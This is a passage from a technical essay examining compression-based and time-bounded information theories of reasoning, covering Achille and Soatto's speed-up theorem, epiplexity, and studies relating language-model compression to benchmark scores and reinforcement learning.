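log₂(speed-up) ≈ Tᵝ − βT / n¹⁻ᵝ,

up to a constant factor. The first term is the most that training can save, and the second is the shortfall because the training set is finite. Longer solutions gain more from training but also need more of it.

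With the constant factor set to 1 and β at 0.8, a solution of 10,000 tokens could gain up to about 1,585 bits. Training on 100,000 tokens achieves about half of this gain, and training on ten billion achieves 95 per cent. Getting within one bit of the maximum takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ tokens. Achille and Soatto estimate that it takes about 100,000, because they assume the requirement grows as T¹·²⁵, but their own formula gives T⁵.

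The result assumes a power law, so they overstate it when they call it a strong theoretical justification for the power laws that researchers observe in reasoning models. No finite collection of text can show that shared information grows without limit. The solution to a new problem may also share less information with the training data than one passage of ordinary text shares with the next.

### The savant

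If it does not matter how long a search takes, the system running it does not need to learn. Achille and Soatto give the example of chess, where a program could find the best move by working through every possible continuation. Training would make the program faster but would not improve its moves. They call a system that solves problems by brute force, without insight, a savant.

The speed-up theorem shows how much a searcher must learn to solve a problem within a given time. If a problem takes 2⁴⁰ steps without experience, a searcher limited to 2¹⁵ steps must have learned 25 relevant bits. With 2³⁰ steps it needs 10 bits, and with 2⁴⁰ it needs none. Achille and Soatto therefore warn that as developers provide more computing power, models may score better while learning less. They recommend measuring success per unit of computing time and penalising time during training, which also encourages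 shorter reasoning traces.

The warning matters most for tasks with short answers. If a checker is available, a multiple-choice question with four options takes at most four guesses. For hard problems, the savant is a long way off, because each doubling of computing time replaces only one bit of learning, and a thousandfold increase replaces about ten. No computer that anyone could build would find a 400-bit solution by brute force.

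The argument also shows only that a system without time pressure does not need to learn, not that it won't learn. Developers first train language models to predict text, and that training rewards better compression whether or not they later penalise the model for slowness.

### Does the view break with Occam's razor?

Achille and Soatto present their theory as a challenge to Occam's razor. They argue that it is misleading to assume that simplicity helps learning, because experience saves the most time when the process behind the data is most complex. They also argue that a reasoner should retain as much as possible from its training data, because a fact that was irrelevant during training may be useful later. The minimum description length principle, by contrast, limits how much a model retains.

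The argument about complexity compares how much experience saves, not how fast the searcher becomes. Suppose solutions come from a 30-bit process in a simple world and a 300-bit process in a complex one, and that in both worlds, someone who knows the process needs another 15 bits to specify a particular solution. Without experience, an ideal searcher needs at most about 45 bits in the simple world and may need about 315 in the complex one. With enough experience, it needs 15 in either. Experience saves more in the complex world only because the searcher starts out worse there. The searcher also has more to learn there, so it needs more data to reach the same speed.

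The theory also depends on compression throughout. I(h:D) is a difference between two description lengths, and Achille and Soatto also prove that compressing a solution by one more bit makes the search twice as fast. Levin recalls arriving at universal search through constructions similar to those behind Kolmogorov complexity.

The theory changes which description should be short. The time a search takes depends on the length of the solution's description given everything the searcher already has, so a long solution may be easy to find. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) revises Occam's razor in the same way, favouring programs that are short for someone with access to all existing information. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who owns a copy needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to identify it. The paper also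 proves that when Solomonoff's method has this access, a predictor can do better only to the extent that it contains additional information about the data.

Their work also shows why a reasoner needs a preference of this kind. No matter how many problems it has solved, any problem could logically come next. Past solutions speed up the next search only if problems keep sharing structure, and expecting them to is an inductive assumption. Achille and Soatto distinguish their approach from induction, but the benefit of experience in their theory depends on induction.

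The two views differ on what to store. A multiplication table takes more space to write out than the rule of repeated addition, so someone who wants only the shortest description would leave it out. But the table makes mental arithmetic faster. Achille and Soatto give the example of an animal that has to predict how things fall. A separate rule for feathers fails in a vacuum, but the animal may survive better with that rule than with correct physics that takes too long to calculate. The published version of their paper adds that what is worth learning depends on what the model can store and retrieve.

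The disagreement is about how to weigh memory against time, and short descriptions remain just as important for search. Achille and Soatto's theory is better understood as completing the compression theory than as replacing it, because code length still determines most of the time a hard search takes, and their theory adds the running time that Kolmogorov complexity leaves out.

### Checkable tasks and ideal searchers

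The speed-up measures how useful knowledge is, not how much someone reasons with it. A prompt that contains the complete solution gives the greatest possible speed-up, but copying out that solution takes hardly any reasoning. The speed-up alone therefore fails the lookup test.

A better measure is the work that remains after learning, l(h|D) + log₂ T(h). This is very low for someone who remembers that seven eights are fifty-six. Multiplying 4,812 by 377 has a short description for anyone who knows the method, so most of the work is running time. Finding a new proof takes a lot of work mainly because the proof's description is long, even for an expert. The measure separates routine calculation from discovery while counting both as work. It also applies to hard questions with short answers. "Print 9/4" is a short program, but if the checker requires a proof that this is the exponent of matrix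 multiplication, the searcher has to find the proof.

The theory needs a reliable checker, however. Achille and Soatto accept that most real problems also involve uncertainty that only data can reduce, but they do not analyze such problems. Nobody can check today whether an emerald dug up next year will be green, so the theory does not cover induction by itself. Checkers can also be incomplete. Software tests cover only some possible inputs, and the first program to pass them may simply list the expected outputs.

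Another problem is that the theorem uses two kinds of code length. The speed-up formula is exact when l(h) and l(h|D) are a model's own code lengths. Achille and Soatto find the greatest possible speed-up by replacing these with the lengths of the shortest programs, which nobody can compute. A real model can gain more than this supposed maximum, because it may start as a poor compressor. If the shortest description of a solution is 40 bits without training and 15 with it, the supposed maximum gain, I(h:D), is 25 bits. A model that needs 1,000 bits before training and 15 afterwards gains 985.

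A real model can also gain far less. Suppose the training data is the product of two 1,024-bit primes, and the solution is the primes themselves. Trial division is a short program that computes the primes from the product, so I(h:D) is nearly 2,000 bits, and the search should become almost 2²⁰⁰⁰ times faster. In practice, training on the product would save almost no time, because factoring it by any published method would take an ordinary computer far too long. I(h:D) includes information that would take too long to extract. Predicting how much time a real learner will save requires a measure that counts only the information it can extract within its time limit.

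## The view that information depends on the reasoner's computing power

Kolmogorov's measure counts information that a learner has no time to extract, such as the prime factors of a very large number. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) still uses compression to measure what data contain, but limits the compressor's computing time. The same data can then hold a lot of information for one learner and very little for another.

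One example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also a short program. Training produced networks that have tens of millions of parameters and play better than any person. Yet someone with the rules, the algorithm and the random seed could regenerate those networks with thousands of hours of computing. The networks therefore have very low Kolmogorov complexity, which would mean that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

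That verdict would be fair if computing time were unlimited, because a brute-force search does not need to know about openings or the value of a bishop. A player with limited time needs such knowledge, and Finzi and colleagues want to measure it. They use AlphaZero only as an illustration and do not quantify how much it learned.

### Three paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues describe three apparent paradoxes, in which information theory seems to contradict experience with machine learning. One concerns the theorem that computing cannot create information. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

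K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant. By this measure, self-play added nothing to the rules of chess, and mathematicians add nothing to their axioms. A blog post about the paper, *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, gives the example of all the theorems that the Lean proof checker accepts. They have a very short description, because a short program can find them all by brute force, yet people find an enormous amount to learn in mathematics. Developers also improve language models by training them on synthetic data, which other models or programs have generated.

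Another paradox is that language models predict English text better from left to right than from right to left. In theory, the order should make almost no difference, because describing x and then y given x takes as many bits as describing y and then x given y, up to a small error. Order matters even more for two large primes and their product, because factoring the product is much harder than multiplying the primes.

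The third paradox is that a model trained on the output of a simple process may have to learn more than how that process works, even though no model can, on average, predict data better than the process that generated them. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the culprit's name in a murder mystery, a model has to work out from the evidence who did it, but the author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards, without doing any detective work.

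### From sophistication to epiplexity

A measure of what there is to learn has to leave out noise. A record of coin tosses has a high Kolmogorov complexity, but nothing in it helps predict the next toss. Sophistication, which grew out of a proposal Kolmogorov made in the 1970s, leaves out noise by counting only the structural part of a near-shortest two-part description of a string x. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, calls this part the model and takes it to be a set of strings that includes x. The whole description may be at most c bits longer than K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x.

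A record of 1,000 coin tosses has low sophistication, because the model "all strings of 1,000 bits" is short and the remaining bits only identify the string. A row of 1,000 zeros also has low sophistication. Strings with high sophistication exist, but a theorem of Chaitin's implies that a given system of axioms cannot prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds some limit, typically no more than a few thousand bits. The measure is also unstable. Antunes and colleagues proved that for some strings, a small change in c lowers it by three quarters of the string's length. Because the measure ignores computing time, AlphaZero's networks also have low sophistication.

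Simply adding a time limit to the definition of sophistication does not help. Finzi and colleagues show that one short program could then serve as the model for every string. It runs whatever program is in the second part of the description and stops when the time is up. Nearly all the information moves into the second part, so every string has about the same low sophistication.

Their own measure, epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"), applies to a source X that can produce many different data sets, each with some probability. The candidates are all programs P that, within T steps, can calculate the probability of any data set and can also generate samples. The best program, P*, minimises

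|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the data sets that X produces. The epiplexity, S_T(X), is the length of the best program, |P*|. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the average code length of the data under that program. The rule is the same as in two-part MDL, except for the limit on computing time.

### Patterns, noise and pseudorandom strings

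Suppose a source produces strings of a million bits. If each string is either 010101… or 101010…, a short program can predict everything after the first bit, so the time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity are both tiny. If the source tosses a fair coin for every bit, an equally short program gives all strings the same probability. The time-bounded entropy is then about a million bits, but the epiplexity is still tiny because there is nothing to learn.

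A pseudorandom generator uses a fixed procedure to expand a short random seed, say 256 bits, into a million bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits because the seed determines every bit, and someone with unlimited time could try every seed. For someone with limited computing time, the output is as unpredictable as coin tosses.

A simulation can start from equally few random bits and produce output that may be unpredictable in some parts, given the time available, but follows regularities in others that a learner can store and reuse.

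| Source of a million bits | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 1 bit | About 1 bit | Tiny |
| Fair coin | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Tiny |
| Pseudorandom generator, 256-bit seed | At most 256 bits | Nearly 1,000,000 bits | Tiny |
| Structured simulation, 256-bit start | At most 256 bits | In between | Can be large |

Finzi and colleagues prove the result for generators that expand k bits into n. Let ε be the greatest advantage that a fast program has in distinguishing the output from coin tosses, meaning the difference between how often it accepts each of them. For a good generator, ε is extremely small. Then

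n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant, and H and S are the time-bounded entropy and epiplexity for programs whose running time grows no faster than some power of n.

The proof uses the fact that a good compressor for the generator's output could also detect that output. Coin tosses almost never compress by 20 bits, because so few strings are compressible. If a fast model often compressed the generator's output by that much, a fast program could recognise the output by checking its code length, but no fast program can. The average saving is therefore at most a bit or two, plus nε. Writing out the string takes only n bits, so the best total description cannot be much longer than that, which leaves almost no bits for the program.

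The seed contains k bits, but for an observer with limited time the output contains nearly n, so a fixed procedure has created information for that observer. This is possible only because the procedure is hard to reverse. If a short, fast program could recover the seed, the observer could describe the output by its seed. Finzi and colleagues therefore advise people who want informative synthetic data to avoid processes with simple, fast inverses.

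Epiplexity is defined for a source rather than a single string. Any one output of a generator has a short, fast program, made up of the generator and the right seed, so its time-limited Kolmogorov complexity Kᵗ is low. Epiplexity requires one program that works for all the outputs, chosen before anyone draws the seed.

A similar theorem resolves the paradox about order. Let X be n random bits and Y a scrambled version of X that is easy to compute but hard to unscramble. A fast observer needs more bits to predict Y and then X than to predict X and then Y, and the difference grows faster than any fixed multiple of log n.

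However, these theorems show only that computation can create noise. Finzi and colleagues also prove a result about epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure: if one-way functions exist, there are sources whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the string in bits. For a string of a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20, whereas Finzi and colleagues describe AlphaZero's weights as containing megabytes of information. The proof also doesn't identify any such source. The claim that computation can create large amounts of learnable structure therefore depends on experiments.

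### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks on the data and estimate how much information the networks end up containing. One of their methods uses prequential coding, in which the surprisals during training add up to the length of a code for both the data and the final network. Subtracting the code length of the same data under the final network gives an estimate of the network's own code length. On a graph of the loss (the average surprisal) during training, this estimate is the area between the curve and its final level.

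For example, suppose the loss over five successive batches of a million tokens is 6, 4, 3.5, 3.25 and 3 bits per token. These losses exceed the final level by 3, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 bits per token, so the estimate is 4.75 million bits. The estimate is zero for noise, because the loss stays flat, and small for a simple pattern, because the loss drops at once. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

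The subtraction relies on the theorem that order makes no difference, and that theorem fails when computing time is limited. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not rigorous, and for most of their experiments they use a stricter one called requential coding, in which a teacher network generates data and a student network learns from them. The code uses only enough bits to cover the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's, so its length does not include the randomness in the data. Requential coding takes two to ten times as long to compute as the subtraction and usually gives an estimate several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

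Another weakness of the prequential estimate is that the formal definition allows a short program that starts with an untrained network and trains it on the data as they arrive. With enough computing power, the best training set for the prequential estimate is as large as the data set, and this short program then achieves the same total code length as the estimate. Nearly all of the program's total counts as entropy, and the definition breaks ties in favour of the shorter program, so the epiplexity would be close to zero. Prequential figures are therefore more useful for comparing data sets than for measuring epiplexity itself. Requential coding can avoid the tie by finding a shorter total code length.

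### Simple rules and complex data

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues gave transformers, the type of network behind language models, a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. They estimated epiplexity for three rules, using 100 million tokens of data for each.

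Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row has simply moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's value if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and the opposite value otherwise. The networks made no progress, so the entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was negligible. Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one neighbour is 1. The loss fell slowly throughout training, which gave medium entropy and high epiplexity.

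The three rules are about equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity does not capture these differences. But the figures also depend heavily on using transformers. A few lines of ordinary code can apply any of the rules 48 times, and doing this for the whole data set takes about five billion cell updates, far less work than training the networks. By the formal definition, rules 30 and 54 should therefore both have tiny epiplexity and almost no entropy at this time limit. Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to one kind of network as a source of error and expect such errors to make little difference in most cases, but here it changes the result completely. The experiment measures what transformers learn under ordinary training, which depends on more than the limit on computing time.

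Finzi and colleagues also tested the effect of order by running rule 30 for only eight steps. Transformers learned to predict the result from the starting row as well as is theoretically possible, but did consistently worse at predicting the starting row from the result.

The other experiment used 5 billion tokens of chess games from the website Lichess and networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters. Some networks trained on the moves of each game followed by the final board, and others on the final board followed by the moves. Inferring the moves from the board is much harder than working out the board from the moves. Entropy and epiplexity were higher with the board first, except at small computing budgets, where the order made no difference.

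Finzi and colleagues then trained 10-million-parameter networks further on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks, solving chess puzzles and judging which side was ahead and by how much. Both kinds of network did equally well on the puzzles, but the ones that had seen the board first were clearly better at the judging task. Finzi and colleagues think that the harder order had taught these networks more about chess positions. The format of the tests could also explain the difference, because the judging task starts with the board, as these networks' earlier training data did, while the puzzles start with moves.

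### Hidden causes and emergent patterns

To study cases like the murder mystery, Finzi and colleagues hid part of the information that had produced the data. In one experiment, networks predicted the result of applying rule 30 four times to 32 cells, without seeing the first h cells of the starting row. The loss fell to h bits, the lowest possible value, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. This would be expected if the networks tried all 2ʰ ways of filling in the hidden cells and ruled out those that the output contradicted. Epiplexity rose with h, although the program that produced the data only ran the rule forwards and deleted some cells.

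In another experiment, the networks predicted sequences of 512 symbols generated from a table that gave the probability of each next symbol after each of eight symbols. They only had to look up the probabilities when they had the whole table, and only had to estimate them from the sequence so far when they had none of it. Epiplexity was highest when some rows were missing and the networks had to do both, although the program that generated the sequences never had to estimate anything.

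Finzi and colleagues conclude that with unlimited computing power there is "no essential gap between deduction and induction", because one could run the process forwards from every possible hidden cause and keep the causes that fit the observations. This is true if one already knows the process and the possible causes. Hume's problem concerns cases where one doesn't, such as predicting whether the next loaf of bread will be nourishing, and no amount of computing can guarantee that such a prediction is correct.

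More computing power usually lets a learner find more structure, but it can also make structure unnecessary. In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, small shapes called gliders travel across the grid. A learner with little computing time can predict better by recognising gliders and learning what happens when they collide, while one with enough time can ignore them and apply the basic rule repeatedly.

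Finzi and colleagues tested this idea with rule 54, run for 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, and others wrote out every fourth row, 16 in all. At low computing budgets the direct networks gave shorter total descriptions, and their epiplexity rose as the budget increased. Beyond a certain budget the step-by-step networks gave shorter descriptions, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Those networks had probably learned the simple rule, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from description lengths. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage.

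*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. One model invented tasks, and their epiplexity rose and then fell as the model solving them got larger. Induction tasks had much higher epiplexity than deduction tasks or abduction tasks (which ask for a cause or input that would explain a result).

How much a learner can gain from data also depends on what it already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that generates market crises. A risk model can learn about panics and forced sales from the simulated prices, but if it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can collapse.

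### Text, images and transfer to new tasks

Training on text improves a network's performance on many other kinds of task, including controlling robots, while training on images usually has narrower benefits. Finzi and colleagues looked for an explanation by measuring the epiplexity of 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. They used networks of up to 160 million parameters and a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text scored highest, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99 per cent of it was random detail, such as the exact values of pixels.

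They also extrapolated to a trillion tokens using scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. With no limit on computing power, their formula gives an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits for text and 5 billion for images of 32 by 32 pixels. For images encoded with a learned vocabulary of visual patterns, it can give about 14 billion. A token of text is not equivalent to a pixel, and the encoding makes a large difference, so the comparison reflects how people prepare data for networks as well as how much structure text and images contain.

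Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee transfer, because a network may learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the next task. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the link between epiplexity and transfer largely untested. They trained one network on each of five kinds of text, including code, Wikipedia and medical papers, and tested each network on seven other tasks. Epiplexity correlated with the average score (r = 0.88), but with only five networks this is barely significant (p = 0.05).

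Su and colleagues then tried to raise epiplexity deliberately. They used an approximation because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out, neither of the original estimates provides a low-compute signal for each batch of training data. They have not proved that raising the approximation also raises true epiplexity. When they used it to choose training text for networks with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 43.3 per cent, compared with 42.2 for ordinary sampling and 42.8 for the best earlier method. For networks a tenth of that size, the advantage over the earlier method was only 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs.

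In another experiment, Su and colleagues had one network write synthetic text to train another. When they rewarded the first network for predictable text, 47 per cent of the four-token sequences in its output were repeats. When they rewarded it only for the second network's progress on the latest batch, its output was close to noise. A reward based on epiplexity, which measured progress on all the text so far, avoided both problems.

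However, the benefit for other tasks was small. The second network's score on a set of language tests rose from 73.9 to 76.7 after training on this text, and to 76.0 after training on text from a writer that had received no rewards. The method had essentially no benefit when both networks started with random weights, so it seems to need a network that has already learned from human text. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes a related limit for language models that train on their own output. Once a round of training offers no more learnable information than the previous one, further training behaves like self-distillation, where a model learns to imitate itself.

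### Learnable structure and inference

Epiplexity does well on the effort test because its definition includes a time limit. Like Hintikka's surface information, it also allows deduction to produce something new for the reasoner.

The measure is less good at distinguishing reasoning from lookup, at least when estimated from loss curves. For example, Achille and Soatto describe an artificial source whose text keeps returning to an endless list of arbitrary yes-or-no facts. A network trained on that text would memorise more and more of the facts, so its loss would fall slowly and the estimate would be high. A network gradually learning a method of calculation could produce the same loss curve.

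Epiplexity also cannot measure the difficulty of one problem with a short answer. A source that always prints 9/4, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has a tiny epiplexity, and it was just as tiny before the exponent was proved. For a source of many problems with their solutions, epiplexity would instead measure how much a learner has to know to predict those solutions in the time available.

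Even then, it would measure knowledge. Two chess programs could use the same trained network in different ways. One plays the first move the network suggests, while the other uses the network to search through thousands of positions. Both have the same learned structure, but the second program reasons much more about each move. An account of inference has to explain what that search adds, and the amount of structure in the network doesn't explain it.

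## Do language models that compress better also reason better?

The views described so far lead to different predictions about language models. If reasoning is a search for shorter descriptions, a model that compresses text into fewer bits should also reason better. If reasoning saves time, better compression of text improves reasoning only when it also shortens the descriptions of solutions. If the structure a model can extract with limited computing power is what matters, whether better compression improves reasoning depends on which structure the text contains.

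### What the theorems settle

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues popularised the claim that language modelling is compression, when they used language models as compressors and compressors as text generators. Generating text with compressors worked much worse. Their method halves a token's weight for every bit the token adds to the compressed file, and files contain a whole number of bits, so the ratio between two weights is always a power of two. If a source produces 0 with a probability of 0.6 and 1 with a probability of 0.4, the closest this method can come is two thirds and one third. Encoding with those probabilities takes about 0.014 more bits per token than encoding with the true ones.

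Mazor and colleagues use this source as an example, and they avoid the repeated error when the compressor preserves alphabetical order. They feed random bits to the decompressor and ask what share of all random strings would produce a text with a given beginning. Because the compressor preserves order, those strings form one unbroken stretch when sorted, and a program can quickly find both ends by binary search. Dividing the length of the stretch for "the cat" by the length of the stretch for "the" gives the probability of "cat" after "the".

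One-way functions can make this impossible for other compressors. Suppose a source prints a million pseudorandom bits and then the 256-bit seed that generated them. A compressor can read the whole text, keep only the seed, and let the receiver regenerate the rest. A fast predictor that reads from left to right meets the million bits before the seed, so it can predict them no better than chance. Any one-way function is enough to build such a generator. Mazor and colleagues show that if one-way functions don't exist, any efficient compressor can be turned into a predictor that is almost as good, at least for sources that a program can sample efficiently.

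Language models are already predictors, so this obstacle does not affect them. But the theorems only relate a model's predictions to the size of a compressed file. Measurements are needed to tell whether models that produce smaller files also give more correct answers.

### The correlation among base models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began this line of measurement in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They tested 31 language models on 12 benchmarks: five of knowledge and common sense, three of programming and four of mathematics. They also measured each model's bits per character on roughly 100 million characters of matching text (web pages, code or mathematics papers). They chose recent text that the models were unlikely to have trained on.

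In each of the three areas, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95, where −1 would mean that every model fell exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. For the three areas combined, the correlation was −0.93, and a straight line predicted average scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points.

All 31 were base models, trained to predict text but not trained further to follow instructions or reason at length. Huang and colleagues left out versions with such training because those are models of conversations rather than of arbitrary text. Five of the benchmarks mostly test what a model knows. One of them, the quiz-question set TriviaQA, fitted the line as well as the programming tests did, so the correlation covers recall as well as reasoning.

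The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the test, for example when Huang and colleagues used compression of web pages to predict mathematics scores. When the models solved mathematics problems by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than compression of either alone. This looks more like familiarity with particular kinds of material than one general ability. Huang and colleagues also excluded three Qwen models from the mathematics fit, because those models predicted the benchmark problems suspiciously well and had probably trained on some of them. The exclusion was sensible, but it removed three models that scored above the fitted line.

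Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tried the same comparison on newer code models and at first found no clear correlation. Many models failed for reasons unrelated to programming. StarCoder2-3B, for example, gave 136 empty answers on one benchmark, but only one empty answer after brief extra training on correctly formatted examples.

Once all the models had received this training, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. The tests now covered writing, repairing and explaining code, and working out what it does, in several programming languages. A logarithmic relation means that each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. If saving 0.1 bits per character raises a score from 20 to 30, saving another 0.1 raises it to 45, where a straight line would give 40. Xuyang and colleagues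 suggest that the earlier study covered a stretch of this curve short enough to look straight.

They report an error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the straight line, although one figure seems to be in units of the score and the other in units of its logarithm. The curve cannot continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100. The fit was worse for individual tasks, especially repairing code, and for the database language SQL. The failed first attempt may be more informative about reasoning than the shape of the curve, because it shows how much a benchmark score can depend on formatting.

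### Scale and training data

Bigger models and longer training improve both compression and benchmark scores. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) measured how well base models compress a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers. Qwen3 needed 3.59 bits per token with 0.6 billion parameters and 2.75 with 14 billion. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, went from 3.29 bits to 2.74 as its training grew from 0.5 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. Compression and benchmark scores could therefore improve together without either affecting the other, just as height and vocabulary both increase with age in children.

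A defender of the compression theory can answer that larger models may reason better because they compress better. If so, correcting for model size removes the effect being studied. This is a good reply, and it means that more data of the same kind will not settle the question. Cases where compression or reasoning changes without the other are more useful.

*zip2zip++* (2026) reports some small exceptions in a language model that merges repeated sequences of tokens into longer units as it reads. Several changes to the model lowered its training loss or perplexity (2 to the power of the average surprisal) but also lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The variant with the best perplexity on Wikipedia text scored 3.3 points lower on GSM8K than the version it came from. Differences of a few points in one model do not overturn a trend across 31 models, but they show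 that a better predictor can be slightly worse at arithmetic.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes scores much more, while the model stays the same size. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Its score rose from 71.1 to 84.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent on harder problems from AIME, an American school contest.

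To find where the improvement came from, they generated solutions with the base model but used the trained model's top-choice token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing these tokens, about 4 per cent of the total, recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain on AIME. Making the base model begin with "Alright", with no other changes, recovered 35 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues measured text compression, which Zhang and colleagues did not, for several base models and their post-trained versions (post-training is everything developers do after the model has learned to predict text). Plain-text compression got worse after post-training, and more so in recent models. For the 36-billion-parameter model Seed-OSS, their figures imply an increase from 2.61 to about 3.20 bits per token, or 22 per cent. Post-training usually raises reasoning scores, so within such a pair the version that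 compresses text worse is usually the better reasoner, which is the reverse of the trend across base models.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger losses to advanced reinforcement learning, but post-training also includes fine-tuning on example answers, and their comparison does not separate the effects of the two. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions much less than fine-tuning does. Reinforcement learning alone may therefore do little damage to text compression, but none of these measurements is evidence that it raises scores by improving compression.

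The two kinds of training also reward different things. If a model raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to one in a hundred, the answer takes about 13 fewer bits to encode, but the model's success rate rises by less than one percentage point. A reward for success therefore barely rewards this improvement. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained directly for success had very poor perplexity. Models rewarded for the log probability of the correct answer did well on both success rate and perplexity, so the trade-off is avoidable.

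A defender can say that the base model already had the ability and that reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. Good evidence supports this in some cases. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each of them within 64 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models overtook the versions trained with reinforcement learning on several mathematics benchmarks when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts.

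But a model with hundreds of attempts may reach some right answers by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. On that measure, reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts.

Achille and Soatto's theory suggests another defence. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the code length of succeeding falls by exactly one bit, so the model has become a better compressor of solutions. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that the base model's original solutions, right and wrong, became less probable during training, which means their code lengths rose. The defence is correct, but it gives up the claim that models that compress text better also reason better. It also explains very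 little, because the code length of succeeding is just the success rate on a logarithmic scale.

### An exact standard for induction

The compression theory's standard for induction is Solomonoff's prior, which nobody can compute. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) built a small version that can be computed. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a simple machine with five instructions, and gave shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff did. They could then calculate the exact probability of each possible answer under this prior, given some examples of what a hidden program does.

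In one task, language models saw inputs and outputs of a hidden program and predicted its output for a new input. The best models answered up to 92 per cent of the questions correctly. In another task, models continued a program's output one step at a time, where each step could add a 0, add a 1 or end the output. But 45 of the 46 models whose probabilities were available were further from the exact probabilities than a baseline that gives these three options equal chances at every step.

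Among 32 models with 0.8 billion to 675 billion parameters, accuracy rose with size, but closeness to the exact probabilities showed no detectable trend. In the two model families where Ozelim and Zenil could compare versions with and without instruction training, the training reduced that closeness but not accuracy.

The figures for the second task can also be read as compression. The models needed about 3.4 bits per symbol on average, while guessing at random among three symbols takes only 1.58. Much of the excess came from the end symbol. The typical model gave it a 44 per cent chance at the first position, where it could not occur, perhaps because of chat training.

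However, the exact standard needed 2.65 bits per symbol on the same strings, so it also did worse than random guessing. Ozelim and Zenil deliberately chose varied tasks, including many whose outputs are improbable under the prior. They also did not tell the models which machine or prior they had used. The distance from the standard therefore doesn't prove that the models reason badly. It does show that a model can often find the right answer even when its probabilities don't resemble a preference for short programs on this machine.

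Another result depends less on the choice of prior. The examples contained no errors, so each new one could only eliminate wrong programs, and a Bayesian reasoner's probability for the true program could never fall. It could still switch temporarily from a right answer to a wrong one if a new example eliminated some of the programs that supported the right answer. The exact Bayesian standard lost a correct answer this way once for every nine it gained, and always recovered. The language models lost about one for every two they gained. A Ministral model with 14 billion parameters lost 9 correct answers in its base version, 39 after instruction training and 54 in its reasoning version.

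### Measuring whole systems in bits

Many AI systems now combine a model with tools, documents and a search procedure. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) assume that a sender and a receiver both have such a system, and measure it by how many more bits the receiver needs to reproduce a target. They value each component by the number of bits it saves.

| Component | Target | Bits without it | Bits with it |
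|---|---|---|---|
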